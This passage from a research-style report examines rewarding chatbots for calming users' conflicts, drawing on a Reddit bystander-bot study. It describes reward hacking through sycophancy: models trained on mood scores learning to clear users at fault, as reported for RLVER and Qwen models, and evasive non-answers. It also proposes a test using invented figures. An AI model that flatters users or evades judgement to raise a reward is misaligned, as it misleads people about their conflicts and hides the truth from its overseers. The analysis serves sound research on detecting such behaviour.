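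This study changed the instructions. Using the judge's scores as a reward instead could have a different effect, because the judge scored only the user's mood. Agreeing that the other person was to blame might raise the scores just as well, as it did with the validation-seekers in RLVER.

The instructions guard against flattery by telling the chatbot to "validate emotions, not attacks on others". They also tell it not to describe people as right or wrong, so it must sometimes be evasive. It could tell the woman that she sounds hurt and that both sisters have needs without mentioning that she broke a confidence. Since the study did not score accuracy or advice, it doesn't show how often this happened.

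### Bots that answered insults on Reddit

Simulated users can't show whether people behave better afterwards. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, tested this on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. A program detected personal insults in public threads, and bots replied to nearly 3,000 of the people who had posted them. Each person received a reply chosen at random from 35 that the researchers had written. The researchers then counted the insults posted over the following week by these people and by a much larger group who got no reply.

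| Strategy | What the reply did | Average insults in the next week |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | – | 1.14 |
| Meme | Posted a joke image about staying calm | 1.17 |
| Compromise | Proposed disagreeing politely | 1.18 |
| Apologise | Said sorry for the tense situation | 1.20 |
| Appreciate | Praised something, then asked for civility | 1.24 |
| Avoid | Urged people to leave the argument | 1.24 |
| Smooth | Offered sympathy or a calming word | 1.25 |
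| Confront | Told people to stop | 1.28 |

None of the strategies had a lower raw average than no reply. These averages don't adjust for people's earlier behaviour, and a few people who post many insults can shift them. But the main analysis found no overall benefit either, as people who received a reply were just as likely to post another insult as those who didn't.

The benefit appeared only among frequent insulters. If x is the percentage of a person's comments in the previous month that were insults, the researchers' model multiplies the expected number of new insults by

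1.064 × 0.987ˣ

for people who received a reply. This is below 1 only when x is above about 5. For someone with x = 20, it predicts 18 percent fewer insults. But insults did not become a smaller share of frequent insulters' comments, and Hemphill and colleagues suggest that these people may simply have become less active.

The researchers name appreciation as the best strategy because it was linked to both fewer insults and a smaller share of insults among frequent insulters. In the same model, however, appreciation was linked to more insults among people who rarely insulted anyone. Only 269 people received such a reply, and with seven strategies and several outcomes, one strategy was likely to look effective by chance. The result is worth following up but too weak to base a reward on.

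One of the appreciative replies told the insulter "You are in the right here" before adding that insults wouldn't change anyone's mind. The bot picked its replies at random, so it could send this one whether or not the insulter was right. If that line reduced insults, it did so partly by flattery, and a reward based only on later insults would encourage more flattery. The study did not report results for individual replies, so the effect of this one is unknown.

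### When calming is the wrong aim

Suppose a woman writes that her partner checks her phone and controls her money, and asks how to stop their arguments. A reward for fewer arguments would favour advising her to give in to him, since that might stop them, although she may need help to leave safely. The nonviolent-communication test counts a refusal to communicate as a sharp escalation. If a developer applied the same rule to relationships, a woman who stopped answering a violent former partner would get the worst possible score.

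Calming a conflict can also be wrong when one side is being treated unjustly. An employee whose manager is withholding her wages may need to file a complaint that will make him furious. A chatbot that persuaded her to see his side and drop the matter would calm the dispute but leave her without her wages. Refusing to say who is right also favours whoever benefits if nothing changes, here the manager.

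Sometimes the user needs a firm correction. If a man won't let his sister hold his baby because he thinks her flu jab has made her contagious, he should hear that the injected vaccine can't give anyone flu. That reply would be right even if he ended the chat angrier than he started.

These exceptions carry a risk because a chatbot gets only one side of the story. If developers rewarded it for spotting abuse, it might label ordinary quarrels as abuse, and some Claude.ai conversations already contained hasty verdicts that a partner was "toxic". A sensible rule would depend on the behaviour the user describes, such as threats, violence or control of money, rather than the labels they use. When the account is unclear, the chatbot can ask whether the user feels safe before suggesting that they talk to their partner. It would still make some mistakes in both directions, but wrongly sending someone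 back to a dangerous partner is usually worse than recommending too much caution.

### A test that flattery and evasion would fail

A fair test of a corrected reward would score replies on hostility, accuracy and warranted disagreement. The conflicts should include users who are at fault, users who are not, and users in danger, and independent people should judge the facts beforehand. The invented figures below show why a hostility score alone is not enough.

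| Chatbot | Hostile replies | Clears users at fault | Clears blameless users | Takes no position | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1% | 80% | 95% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Evasive | 1% | 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.4 |
| Contrary | 1% | 5% | 30% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Discerning | 1% | 10% | 85% | 5% | 2.3 |

All four chatbots are equally polite. In a test with only users at fault, the evasive and contrary chatbots would score above the discerning one because they clear fewer of those users. Adding blameless users shows that these two chatbots rarely clear anyone. The discerning chatbot has the highest d′ because it tells the two groups apart, and the share of replies that take no position distinguishes the evasive chatbot from the overly critical one. Factual accuracy needs a separate score because a chatbot can judge a quarrel correctly and still repeat a user's false claim about vaccines.

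Existing benchmarks may miss these differences. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen models became much more willing to clear people who were at fault, but their scores on standard tests of sycophancy and empathy barely changed. The test should therefore include some users who ask for honesty and some who ask for reassurance, because a good chatbot would give both the same verdict, even if in different words.

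The dispute over warmth also shows the need for a control. Researchers should train two copies of the same model on the same conversations, with a calming score in the reward for only one of them. Otherwise they could mistake the side effects of extra training for the effects of the score. They should also report what share of users in the training conversations wanted validation.

Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers with real conflicts to the two chatbots and follow them for at least a month. The Reddit study is a useful model because it counted what people did afterwards, though its one-week follow-up is short for a family quarrel. Researchers could ask users whether they apologised, got back in touch or sent further insults. They could also ask the other person, if that person agrees and it is safe. They would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance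 of detecting a rise in apologies from 50 to 55 percent. They would have to count apologies separately for users who were at fault and users who were not, because an apology from someone who did nothing wrong may mean only that the chatbot persuaded them to give in.
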